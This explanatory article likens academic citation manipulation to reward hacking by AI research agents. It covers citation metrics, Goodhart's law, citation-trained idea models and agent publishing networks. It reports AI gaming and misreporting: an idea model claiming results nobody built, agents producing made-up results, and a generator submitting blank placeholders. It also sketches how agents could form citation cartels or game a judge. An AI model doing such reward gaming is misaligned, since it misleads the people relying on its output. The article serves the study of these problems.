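# Citation manipulation in science as a model for reward gaming by AI research agents

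## How citations are counted and how a proxy is gamed

Citation manipulation is the practice of adding, demanding or trading references that a paper has no scholarly need for, in order to raise someone's citation figures. Scientists, editors and journals have done it for decades because universities, funders and publishers reward high citation figures. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publication data, have built methods to catch it. AI systems that write papers now encounter the same figures, and developers have trained some models directly on citation data. The history of citation manipulation is therefore a record of people doing what AI researchers call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse on the goal behind it.

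A citation is a reference in one work to an earlier one, included in the reference list and usually mentioned in the text where it is relevant. Scientists cite to acknowledge the work they build on, but *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) observes that citations have arguably become a synonym for scientific success. Citation credit is any reward or standing that an author, journal or AI agent receives because of citations to its work. The same paper notes that every scientist builds on their own earlier work and that of close collaborators, so an outsider can hardly ever be certain whether an author cited a work out of need or to raise a citation count.

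### Citation databases

The first large citation index, Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, began in 1963 with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations (Borrego and Urbano, *OpenAlex*, 2025). It later became part of Web of Science, which for years had almost no competitor for evaluating research. In 2004 the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus and Google launched Google Scholar. OpenAlex, a free database from a nonprofit, followed in 2022 and held 271 million works by November 2025.

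These databases differ most in how they select documents. Expert editors at Web of Science and Scopus choose journals, conference proceedings and books by set criteria, while Google Scholar's crawlers take in any document on the academic web that looks scholarly. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2019) compared the three on almost 2.5 million citations to very highly cited documents. For social science articles, Google Scholar found 94% of the citations, Scopus 43% and Web of Science 35%. Much of the surplus was ordinary scholarship, since about 60% of the citations that only Google Scholar found came from theses, books, preprints and other works outside journals. The databases also ranked the cited documents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations mostly above 0.90, so for honest citations the choice of database changes the counts far more than the ranking.

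The choice of database matters a great deal for planted citations, because Scopus requires the citing paper to appear in a source that its advisers have approved, whereas for Google Scholar a file posted online may be enough. For *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) put false papers online, and citation counts rose once Google Scholar had indexed them. A decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues picked five authors with highly irregular Google Scholar profiles and matched each with a similar author. In the year when each author's citations peaked, 96% of the suspicious authors' citations were missing from Scopus, against 43% for the matched authors. These five hand-picked profiles show that planting citations works, but not how common it is. The team also confirmed that it works by buying 50 citations for a fictional author.

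Open databases are also vulnerable through the data that publishers supply. OpenAlex draws heavily on Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit each paper's title, authors and references, and Crossref does not clean what it receives. Borrego and Urbano describe an analysis of three journals from a single publisher, which found that at least 9% of the references were "sneaked", meaning that they appeared in the publisher's deposit but not in the published articles. A reader of the article would have found nothing wrong, but databases that relied on Crossref copied the extra citations.

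### The journal impact factor

The best-known measure for journals is the journal impact factor, which the company Clarivate calculates every year from Web of Science. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as follows for the year 2025:

*impact factor = citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024*

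Articles and reviews are the "citable items". If a journal published 100 of them in the two years and collected 150 citations in 2025, its impact factor is 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5. Another 60 citations, which could all fit in a couple of long reference lists, would raise it to 210 ÷ 100 = 2.1. That can raise the journal's rank a lot, because Clarivate ranks journals within subject categories and the values often lie close together. Clarivate gives the example of a category of ten journals with values from 0.5 to 1.8. A journal at 1.5 ties for third place, in the second quartile, but would come first at 2.1.

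A journal's 2025 impact factor counts only citations to items published in 2023 and 2024, so a manipulator has to aim citations at those two years. Citations to editorials and letters count in the numerator, but the editorials and letters themselves don't count in the denominator, so a journal can gain citations from them without diluting its average. Since the 2025 release, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers but kept the retracted papers in the denominator. A planted citation therefore counts unless the citing paper is retracted before the end of the data year.

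Garfield and his colleague Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor to help them select journals for their index. It describes a journal as a whole, and Clarivate warns that it does not reflect how often other authors cite any particular article.

### The h-index

The usual measure for individual scientists is the h-index, which the physicist Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. It is the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. For example, a scientist whose five papers have 12, 7, 5, 3 and 2 citations has an h-index of 3. Four of the papers have at least 3 citations, but an h-index of 4 would require four papers with at least 4, and only three have that many.

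One more citation to the fourth paper would raise h to 4, because four papers would then have at least four citations each. A hundred more citations to the first paper would leave h at 3. Hirsch thought self-citation would distort h less than it distorts a total count, since most self-citations go to papers where they don't affect h. But he added that scientists who wanted to raise their h would naturally target the papers just short of the citations needed to count toward it.

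### Who rewards high values

Hirsch meant his h-index to be used in decisions about hiring, promotion and grants. He suggested an h of about 10 to 12 for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship, but cautioned that one number gives only a rough picture of a scientist. Two decades later, *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) describes the h-index, citation counts and impact factors as deeply embedded in hiring, promotion and funding. All three give a citation from a co-author the same weight as one from a stranger.

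Ibrahim and colleagues sent a survey to more than 30,000 faculty members at the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Most of those who replied consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates, and over 60% of this group take the counts mainly from Google Scholar, the database where citations are easiest to plant. Scientists also face pressure from above. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes both managers and academics adjusting their behaviour to the indicators, managers to improve their institution's performance and academics often simply to survive.

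Librarians use Clarivate's reports to build their collections, and researchers use them to decide where to submit manuscripts. A higher impact factor can therefore bring a publisher more subscriptions and submissions.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Nobody can directly measure how much a scientist has contributed to knowledge, so committees count citations. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

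In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use citation counts as an example of a proxy for being a good scientist. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and examine how M relates to G among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution, M remains informative about G until selection becomes extremely strict. If large errors are somewhat more frequent, there can be a point beyond which a higher M brings no improvement in G, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, very large errors are more common than very large values of G, and the relation can turn negative, so that selecting for a still higher M lowers G.

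By their figures for such error-prone measures, selecting less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive even if M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Bought citations come in bulk and go to a few people, which is roughly the pattern that makes very large errors common. The basic model also assumes that the error is unrelated to true quality, which is doubtful for citations, since scientists with weak work may have the most to gain from buying them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the size of the largest errors depends on quality, and selecting harder on the measure then does unlimited damage to the goal. Manipulators also create the error deliberately once they know the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways Goodhart's law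 operates, and citation manipulation fits the "adversarial" one better than it fits a model of random error.

The publication record is consistent with Goodhart's law, but it does not isolate manipulation as the cause. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and found that author lists and reference lists had grown longer and self-citation had increased. They concluded that the common measures had become targets, though larger research teams and easier literature searches would produce some of the same trends. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, found that the correlation between the h-index and scientific awards had fallen substantially across four fields. They associate this fall with changing patterns of authorship, and the fall is smaller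 when co-authors share the credit for a paper instead of each receiving all of it. Some of the extra co-authors may have been added in response to the h-index, but the correlation does not show whether they were.

### Reward hacking

AI developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward meant to reflect how well it did. The reward is nearly always a proxy for the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true goal; "reward gaming" here means the same. The paper calls a proxy hackable if switching from some policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, to another would raise the proxy score and lower the true score.

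Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. If the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, its reward is 0 and the value to the owner is 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises to 1 and the value to the owner falls to 1. If the reward counted both the attic and the bedroom, no switch could raise the reward while lowering the value to the owner, so the proxy would be safe even though it leaves out the kitchen. They also mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

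Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all possible policies, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant, a case with no practical use. Their definition is deliberately strict. A proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even if nobody ever finds that change. In the experiments they cite, the proxy and the true reward often rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence of safety. If the same holds for citation measures, a cleverer formula is unlikely to make manipulation impossible, and the practical question is how easily people or machines will discover ways to manipulate it.

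*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, and both have counterparts in citation data. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent can score well without breaking the rules. The journal with 60 extra citations is an example if the references are real but irrelevant, since its impact factor rises while readers who follow the references waste their time. In the second, the agent avoids doing the task by exploiting a gap in its environment. Sneaked references do this by exploiting the lack of checks on the data that publishers send to databases. Fixing a flawed reward means changing what earns credit, whereas the second kind can be addressed by closing the gap.

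The definition from Skalse and colleagues compares scores, so it can be applied without knowing the motive. This is useful for citations, because people's motives are hard to establish, and even more useful for software, because it is unclear what a motive would be.

### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as choosing questions, running analyses and writing papers, with little supervision. This excludes a chatbot that summarises an article on request. When a research agent compiles a paper's reference list, every reference it adds can raise somebody's citation credit, possibly the agent's own.

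It is unclear how well the record of human citation manipulation predicts what AI research agents will do. The pressures that lead people to manipulate citations are fairly well understood. Some of them, such as the need for tenure, have no obvious equivalent in software, but a reward for citations can have a very direct one. It is also uncertain whether the methods for detecting manipulation carry over, because bibliometricians based them on assumptions about how people write, collaborate and cite.

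## Where AI research agents already earn credit from citations

Developers have used citation counts to train models that propose research ideas, and one experimental network of agents keeps a public record of how many citations each agent has received. There are also publishing platforms for agents, although the two described below do not count citations themselves. The opportunities for manipulation differ because the training reward is only a prediction of citations, whereas agents in a network or on a platform can actually cite one another.

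### Training on citation counts

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two language models. The first, Scientific Judge, learned to predict which of two papers had more citations. The second, Scientific Thinker, then learned to propose research ideas that Scientific Judge would rate above other ideas.

The training data came from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, where scientists share their papers. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. They labelled the more cited paper as the better one, and kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, 20 citations against 12 qualifies, because the difference of 8 is 40% of 20, but 100 against 80 does not. This left 720,341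 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

For each pair, the judge received the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning and picked one paper. The reward was 1 if that paper had more citations and 0 if it had fewer. The judge answered eight times for each pair, and the training algorithm made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and counted only answers that were right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training improved a judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, and one with 4 billion from 58.1% to 77.3%. OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. The judges did about as well on papers from 2025, which are newer than the training data. Training also helped when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, so differences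 in fame between authors don't explain the improvement. However, the papers in each main test pair differed by at least 32 citations and at least 50%, so they were easier to tell apart than many of the training pairs.

Scientific Thinker starts from the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. During training it wrote eight versions for each paper. The 4-billion-parameter judge compared every version with each of the others, under the instruction to say which had the higher citation count if both were published at the same time. The reward was the share of these comparisons that an idea won:

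*reward = number of other ideas beaten ÷ 7*

In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. The average reward in each group is 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The reward can therefore be used to find the best idea in a group, but not to tell whether ideas are improving overall.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, choose between ideas by majority vote. The larger Thinker's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with ideas from the same model before training, and the smaller one's won 76.5%. Against ideas written by the three evaluating models, the larger Thinker won 54.2% of comparisons on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

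These win rates measure predicted citations, since the three models answered the same question about citation counts that the judge was trained on. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of real pairs, but nobody has carried out or cited the Thinker's ideas, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

One of their experiments also suggests that citation data contributed less than the headline figures imply. When they repeated the Thinker's training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the larger Thinker still beat its starting version in 73.0% of comparisons. Most of the improvement over an even 50% therefore came from optimising for a language model's opinion of what would attract citations. Language models also did the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences they share.

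Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, built a similar system for computer science, but it rewards an idea for its predicted level of citations instead of its wins over other ideas. They used a language model to extract the research goal and the main idea from about 100,000 papers, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five categories, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more. Their reward model predicts the category from the goal and the idea. The reward rises in equal steps from 0 for the lowest category to 5 for the highest.

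This reward model correctly classified 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Kale and colleagues used it to train an idea-writing model and had three GPT models judge whether each idea was impactful relative to the one in the original paper. By majority vote, 51.66% of the trained model's ideas were impactful, compared with 30.66% of the starting model's. The percentages depended heavily on the evaluator, with GPT-5.1 rating 19.9% of the trained model's ideas as impactful and GPT-4.1 rating 81.8% as impactful. All three preferred the trained model to the starting model, so the evidence that training raised the ratings is much stronger than the evidence for how much it raised them.

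### Gaming a predicted citation count

Both systems base the reward on a model's prediction of citations, which are themselves a proxy for scientific impact. The prediction depends only on a short text. A citation cartel, a group whose members exchange citations to raise their citation metrics, would gain nothing during this training because the ideas are unpublished and the reward does not count actual citations. But an idea-writing model can raise its reward by using wording that the judge tends to favour, even if the idea is no better.

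Kale and colleagues argue that Tong and colleagues' judge is sensitive to surface cues, such as how an abstract phrases its results or how popular its topic is, because it compares papers with different goals. Their own reward model assesses each idea against a stated goal. To limit reward hacking, they trained it on different papers from those they used for the idea-writing model.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the problem may remain. The goal was to detect attempts to fool face-recognition systems by combining colour, infrared and depth images. The trained model proposed a named design and claimed that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had built it. The starting model's idea for the same goal claimed no results. A single example can't establish why the trained model made the claim, but claiming results is an easy way to make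 an idea look more citable.

An outside test also found that the judge's accuracy depends strongly on the material. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge and 22 other evaluators on pairs of research ideas, where guessing would score 50%. The judge scored 60.6% on pairs labelled by citations, the best result of the 23, but only 51.6% on pairs labelled by peer review. On 50 further pairs, each with one idea from a human and one from a language model, it agreed with human experts only 20% of the time. Random errors would give about 50% agreement, so the judge must have been favouring some feature of the ideas that the experts did not value.

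Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% accuracy for their larger judge on pairs labelled by review scores. They had chosen papers from the top and bottom tenths of conference submissions, whereas Xin and colleagues required a gap of only half a point between the average scores of an accepted and a rejected paper. The judge had also trained on titles and abstracts, but Xin and colleagues presented ideas in a five-part format. The judge seems able to recognise large differences in quality but not small ones. A tournament among eight follow-ups to the same paper probably contains many close comparisons, where wording could easily decide the result.

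Developers may also find such gaming hard to notice in the Thinker's tournament, because the average reward would stay at 0.5 whatever the ideas contained. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), by contrast, the average reward jumped when an idea generator began submitting blank placeholders that its judge filled in.

Citation cartels can still affect training indirectly, through the labels. In the pair with 20 and 12 citations, 17 planted citations to the second paper would put it ahead by 29 to 20. The difference of 9 is 31% of 29, enough to reverse the label. Creating a false label where none existed takes fewer citations. Two papers with 10 citations each would not form a pair, but 8 planted citations would put one ahead by 18 to 10. In the system of Kale and colleagues, a five-year-old paper with 20 citations has 4 a year, and five more citations would raise it to 5 a year and into the next category.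 The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought for a fictional author would be enough for any of these cases, if the database behind the labels counted them.

Neither paper lists removing self-citations or suspicious citations among the steps for building its dataset. A few scattered false labels would do little harm among 720,341 pairs. Manipulated papers would be more harmful if they resembled one another in topic or phrasing, because the judge could learn that these features predict citations and the idea-writing model could then reproduce them. Agents could eventually influence the labels too, if developers train on data that includes agent-written papers and the citations between them.

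### Citations as reputation in ASCollab

Agents can already cite one another in ASCollab, a network that Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) described in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Its 16 agents search shared cancer datasets for new findings over 40 rounds. All run on the language model GPT-4o, but each has its own areas of expertise and research style.

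In every round, each agent chooses a question, analyses the data and writes a report. It can search the scientific literature and the network's archive, and invite other agents to collaborate. Two agents with relevant expertise then score the report for its support, soundness, significance and originality, without knowing who wrote it. A separate agent compares the reports in small groups, and the best half of the round's reports enter the archive. This adds 8 reports per round, or 320 over the whole run.

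The system counts the references to archive papers in each accepted report. It adds these citations to the records of the cited papers and to the profiles of the agents that wrote them. The profiles form a public registry, which also lists each agent's expertise and number of accepted papers. Agents can search the registry for collaborators and see each agent's citation count.

Nobody tells the agents to seek citations. Their general instruction is to "discover novel, strongly supported, and scientifically significant findings", and the more detailed prompts for reports and reviews call for evidence, sound methods and originality. The report prompt also forbids made-up references.

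A high citation count brings no automatic benefit either. The registry search matches agents by expertise, reviewers don't see the author's identity, and every agent has the same limit of 40 steps per round. The developers also don't retrain GPT-4o between rounds, so citations can't reinforce behaviour as a training reward would. The count can matter only if other agents consider it, for instance by preferring a much-cited collaborator.

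Liu and colleagues assume in their theoretical model that reputation affects how much attention agents give one another, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They compared the network with agents that worked alone, and an expert rated the network's leading findings more novel and higher in quality. The lone agents could not use the archive or the registry, so the advantage may come entirely from reading earlier papers and collaborating.

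Agents in such a network could easily inflate their citation counts. Suppose two agents each have a paper accepted in every second round, and each paper cites all of the other agent's earlier ones. After 40 rounds, each agent has 20 papers and 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 citations from its partner. References to archive papers include the cited agent's identifier, so an agent can see whose count it is raising. Reviewers can see the identifier too, but they don't know who wrote the paper under review, so they can't recognise self-citations or reciprocal citations.

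Liu and colleagues report no such exchange, but their network analysis covers collaborations rather than citations. They do describe one case of agents using each other's work in an ordinary scholarly way. A report on three genes in kidney cancer cited two earlier archive papers about the same form of cell death and extended the analysis to further genes.

Other designs use citations for more than a figure in an agent's profile. *Traxia* (2026) proposes an h-index that would determine an agent's tier and its access to some platform functions.

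### AgentRxiv and aiXiv

Platforms can publish agents' papers without counting citations. AgentRxiv (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is a server where groups of agents share papers as soon as they finish them. When an agent searches it, the server returns the papers whose text most closely matches the query. Its design includes no citation count for display or ranking.

The agents in this project worked toward other measures. Their task was to find prompting methods that would improve a language model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% over the course of 40 papers. During writing, a language model also scored drafts by the criteria of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and the system continued with the highest-scoring draft. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this scoring encouraged some of the made-up results they found.

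The papers that a search returns on AgentRxiv still shape later research. Agents reviewed five earlier papers from the server before each project, and without this access their accuracy stalled at just under 74%. The search ranks papers by text similarity, so an agent could make its paper more visible by including phrases that other agents are likely to search for. If AgentRxiv ranked papers by citations instead, as some search tools for human researchers do, agents could make their papers more visible by citing one another.

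*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal platform that accepts research proposals and papers from both AI systems and humans. Five language models vote on each submission, and three votes in favour are enough for publication. Users can like and comment on submissions, and the developers intend these reactions as feedback for the agents. The paper does not describe a citation count.

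However, every accepted submission receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that databases use to match references to papers. If an outside database indexes aiXiv, it can count the citations in these papers even though the platform does not. Agents could then raise the citation counts of other agents, or of human scientists, in the databases that universities already use. Getting the three required votes is harder than posting a file online for Google Scholar to find, but all the voters are language models.

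The aiXiv review process also gives agents a reason to add references. Its reviewing agents search the literature and can point out missing citations, and authors are supposed to add the recommended ones when they revise. In a test with ten papers, one passed the vote before revision and seven passed afterwards. The revisions changed many things, so it is unclear whether the extra references contributed. Still, an agent trying to get a paper accepted has little reason to refuse a recommended citation.

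Zhang and colleagues plan to add reinforcement learning to the platform, using its papers, reviews and revisions as training material, but they have not specified the reward. If the reward depended on acceptance, agents could learn to add whatever references the reviewers recommend. If it included citations from other papers on the platform, a citation cartel could directly raise its members' rewards.

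## Self-citation and the limits placed on it

A self-citation is a citation from an author, journal or agent to its own earlier work. Bibliometricians also apply the term to institutions and countries. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) defines it as a citation that an entity receives from a publication it produced itself. A journal self-citation links two articles in the same journal and counts toward the impact factor, which gives editors a reason to demand them. A country self-citation links two papers from the same country, whose authors may never have met.

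Even for individual authors, self-citation has two definitions. Suppose Rossi and Bianchi write a paper together, and Bianchi later cites it in a paper of her own. Under an author-based definition, this is a self-citation for Bianchi and an ordinary citation for Rossi. Under a publication-based definition, it is a self-citation for both, because the two papers share an author.

The publication-based definition is easier to apply, since it only requires comparing two lists of names, but it gives much higher figures. In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) describe a study of Norwegian papers in which self-citations made up 21% of all citations under this definition and 11% under the author-based one. They also checked the record of an Italian researcher in a ranking of highly cited scientists. The ranking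 used the publication-based definition and gave her a self-citation share of 92%, but her own self-citations made up less than 25%. Nearly all her papers had a more prolific co-author, whose self-citations the ranking also attributed to her.

### Why scientists cite themselves

Many self-citations are necessary because scientists build on their own earlier work. Leaving them out would make the new work look more novel than it is, according to *Why self-citations are not usually problematic*. According to the same guide, self-citations make up 5% or less of the citations that most highly cited academics receive. The share is often much higher for junior academics, partly because citations from other people can take years to appear in print.

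Self-citation may also attract readers. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional self-citation adds roughly one citation from others after a year and roughly three after five years. Authors may cite their better papers more often, so self-citation may not have caused all of the increase. If it caused some, it would raise an author's score even under a measure that excluded self-citations.

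The share of self-citations also depends on whether one counts the references an author gives or the citations an author receives. If an author's list of 100 references includes five self-citations, these make up 5% of the references given, but 100% of the citations received if nobody else cites the author's work. Baccini and Petrovich consider the share of citations received a better sign of strategic self-citation, because authors can lengthen their reference lists but have little control over what others cite.

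### Italy's citation thresholds

Italy is the most closely studied case of an incentive to self-cite. A 2010 law required anyone seeking a post as associate or full professor to obtain a national qualification first. Under rules published in 2012, candidates in the sciences normally had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations and h-index, with self-citations counted in full. A government agency initially set each threshold at the median for professors who already held the rank.

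Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Self-citations increased in managerial engineering, psychiatry and genetics, which had citation thresholds. They did not increase significantly in applied economics, the comparison discipline, where qualification committees did not use citation counts. In managerial engineering, self-citations rose between 2011 and 2014 by 179% for assistant professors, 91% for associate professors and 43% for full professors. The increases were larger for scientists with relatively few citations, who had the most to gain.

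The 179% increase amounts to only 0.85 extra self-citations because the starting level was very low. Assistant professors in psychiatry added 1.88, an increase of 73%. Abramo and colleagues consider the method rigorous but object that the study covers too few fields to support conclusions about Italian science as a whole.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, examined the whole country. They wanted a measure that would also respond to groups of Italian scientists citing one another, so they calculated what they call inwardness:

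*inwardness = citations from papers that share a country with the cited paper ÷ all citations received × 100*

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% for papers published in 2000 to 30.73% for those published in 2016. Until about 2009 it rose in parallel with the British, German and French figures. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points, compared with 5.47 in Germany and an average of 3.98 in the G10, a group of eleven industrial countries that includes Italy. In 23 of 27 research fields, Italy had the largest increase in the group.

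Baccini and colleagues inferred gaming by ruling out other explanations for these figures, which do not themselves show anyone gaming the system. More international collaboration would raise inwardness, but Italy's collaboration had stayed fairly stable. Italian scientists might have moved into narrower topics with fewer papers to cite, but they would have had to do so suddenly, in most fields and only in Italy.

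Abramo and colleagues raised several objections to the measure. If a French scientist cites a paper with French and Italian authors, the citation counts toward Italy's inwardness even if no Italian had any part in citing it. Inwardness can also rise while self-citations fall, if total citations fall faster. The data included the humanities and researchers outside universities, who did not face the citation thresholds. The acceleration began around 2010, before the detailed rules existed. Baccini and colleagues had anticipated this last objection, explaining that a citation made in 2013 to a paper from 2010 raises the figure for 2010.

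Baccini and Petrovich later found another flaw in the 2019 study, which had counted all citations up to 2016. Papers from 2000 therefore had 17 years to collect citations, while papers from 2016 had only one. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so the shorter period inflated the figures for recent papers. When Baccini and Petrovich gave every paper two years, the share of country self-citations fell over time in most of the 50 countries they examined. The method had produced the earlier rise across the G10. Italy was still the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, even when they counted only Italian authors' citations of their own papers, which answers the objection about foreign co-authors.

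Eleven other countries also had anomalous trends, and all had adopted policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. In Malaysia, the rise came in the years after a 2007 plan to improve academic publications. The plan's only indicator was the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations. But many governments reward publication in some way, so this pattern supports incentives as the explanation only if countries with normal trends had weaker ones.

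In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) disputed the original finding with data on about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists. The 2,303 Italians among them had a similar distribution of self-citations to the French, German and Japanese scientists. However, 2.08% of the Italians had at least as many self-citations as citations from others, compared with 0.21% to 0.56% in the five other countries examined. The data are also poorly suited to the question, since few scientists at this level would need extra citations to pass a threshold set at the median. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggest that any effect is probably concentrated among less cited scientists.

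The best estimate of the effect's size comes from Abramo and colleagues, who analysed 15,037 Italian professors in fields with citation thresholds. Self-citations per publication rose from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Part of this increase had ordinary causes, such as professors having more earlier papers to cite. Abramo and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier papers, the number of co-authors, the breadth of each professor's research and other factors, and estimated an increase of 9.5%.

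Self-citations increased by 15% among assistant and associate professors who had not qualified in 2012, but by only 3.3% among associate professors who had already qualified for the highest rank. Other results fit the incentive less well. Full professors increased their self-citations by 9.9%, although they needed to meet thresholds only if they wanted to sit on the qualification committees. Assistant professors who had qualified for the next rank, and would need a further qualification to become full professors, increased theirs by only 4.2%. The study had no comparison group outside Italy, though its year-by-year estimates show a notable jump in 2013.

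In the unadjusted data, about 41% of the professors did not increase their self-citation rate, and only 22 of 14,259 had an extreme increase. The data cannot show how many of the additional citations were unnecessary, because some professors may have become more careful about crediting their own work once citations affected their careers.

### How much is too much

The simplest limit is a fixed cutoff, such as treating scientists as suspect if more than 25% of their citations are self-citations. A junior scientist with four citations from others and two from their own papers would exceed it, at 33%. An established scientist with 3,800 citations from others and 200 self-citations would be at 5%, despite having 100 times as many self-citations. Self-citation also varies widely by field. In 2008–2012, Italian physicists averaged 3.18 self-citations per publication, and industrial and information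 engineers averaged 0.86.

Flagging scientists whose self-citation rates fall far outside the normal range for their field accounts for differences between fields, but not for differences in how much of their own earlier work scientists can cite. In the model of Abramo and colleagues, which already accounts for field, moving from the lower to the upper quartile in the number of recent papers multiplies the expected self-citation rate by 2.6.

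Physics World's *How much self promotion is enough* reports an analysis of more than 1.5 million papers in which men cited their own work 70% more than women did over the last two decades covered. Among Italian professors, however, Abramo and colleagues found that women's self-citation rate was 7.7% higher than that of men with the same number of papers and similar circumstances. The two populations differ, but the results probably contrast largely because men had more earlier papers to cite.

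A search for outliers also misses an increase that most of a field shares. If every professor adds one self-citation to every ten, the normal range rises and nobody stands out. Abramo and colleagues point out that such a general increase would also raise the Italian thresholds, so nobody would really benefit. But the actual increase was uneven, so professors who did not join in could fall behind.

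Another option is to remove self-citations from the count, which both Seeber and colleagues and D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommend. Abramo and colleagues object that this would penalise honest scientists, especially productive ones in specialised fields. They estimate that it would remove ten legitimate self-citations for each one that might be illegitimate. Their objection is strongest if a citation count is supposed to reflect everything a scientist has contributed. It is much weaker if the count is supposed to measure influence on other people, because even an honest self-citation is not evidence of that influence.

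Removing self-citations does not affect groups who cite one another, so Seeber and colleagues also propose giving less value to each additional citation from the same author. Alam's tool classifies citations by how closely the citing and cited authors are connected. One of its scores counts only citations from outside a scientist's network, which by default includes co-authors of co-authors. The other gives partial credit to citations from inside the network. The tool uses ORCID, a system of persistent identifiers for researchers, to establish who wrote what, and it puts citations with insufficient information in a separate category. Alam describes the weights for partial credit as experimental and advises against using either score in hiring.

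### A discounted h-index for agents

*Traxia*, a 2026 specification for a platform where AI agents publish and review papers, combines partial credit with the h-index because agents can automate self-citation on a large scale. Parts of the platform exist as a prototype, but the specification contains no empirical results.

Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a link to the ORCID of a human researcher. The platform gives a citation a weight of 0.1 if it comes from the same agent or from another agent with the same ORCID, and a weight of 1 otherwise:

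*weighted citations = citations from unlinked authors + 0.1 × citations from linked authors*

The platform calculates each agent's h-index from these weighted citations. The score determines the agent's tier, from Bronze to Platinum, and its privileges, such as offering rewards for answers to research questions and betting reputation on the outcome of future research.

Suppose an agent has ten papers with three citations each, all from unlinked authors. Its h-index is 3, because none of the papers has a fourth citation. To reach 10, each of the ten papers needs seven more weighted citations. The agent could write new papers that each cite all ten, but every new paper would add only 0.1 to each count. It would need 70 of them:

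*3 + 70 × 0.1 = 10*

If an unlinked agent wrote the new papers instead, 7 would be enough, because 3 + 7 × 1 = 10. With the discount, the manipulation takes ten times as many papers, but the discount only applies if the platform knows that the two agents are connected.

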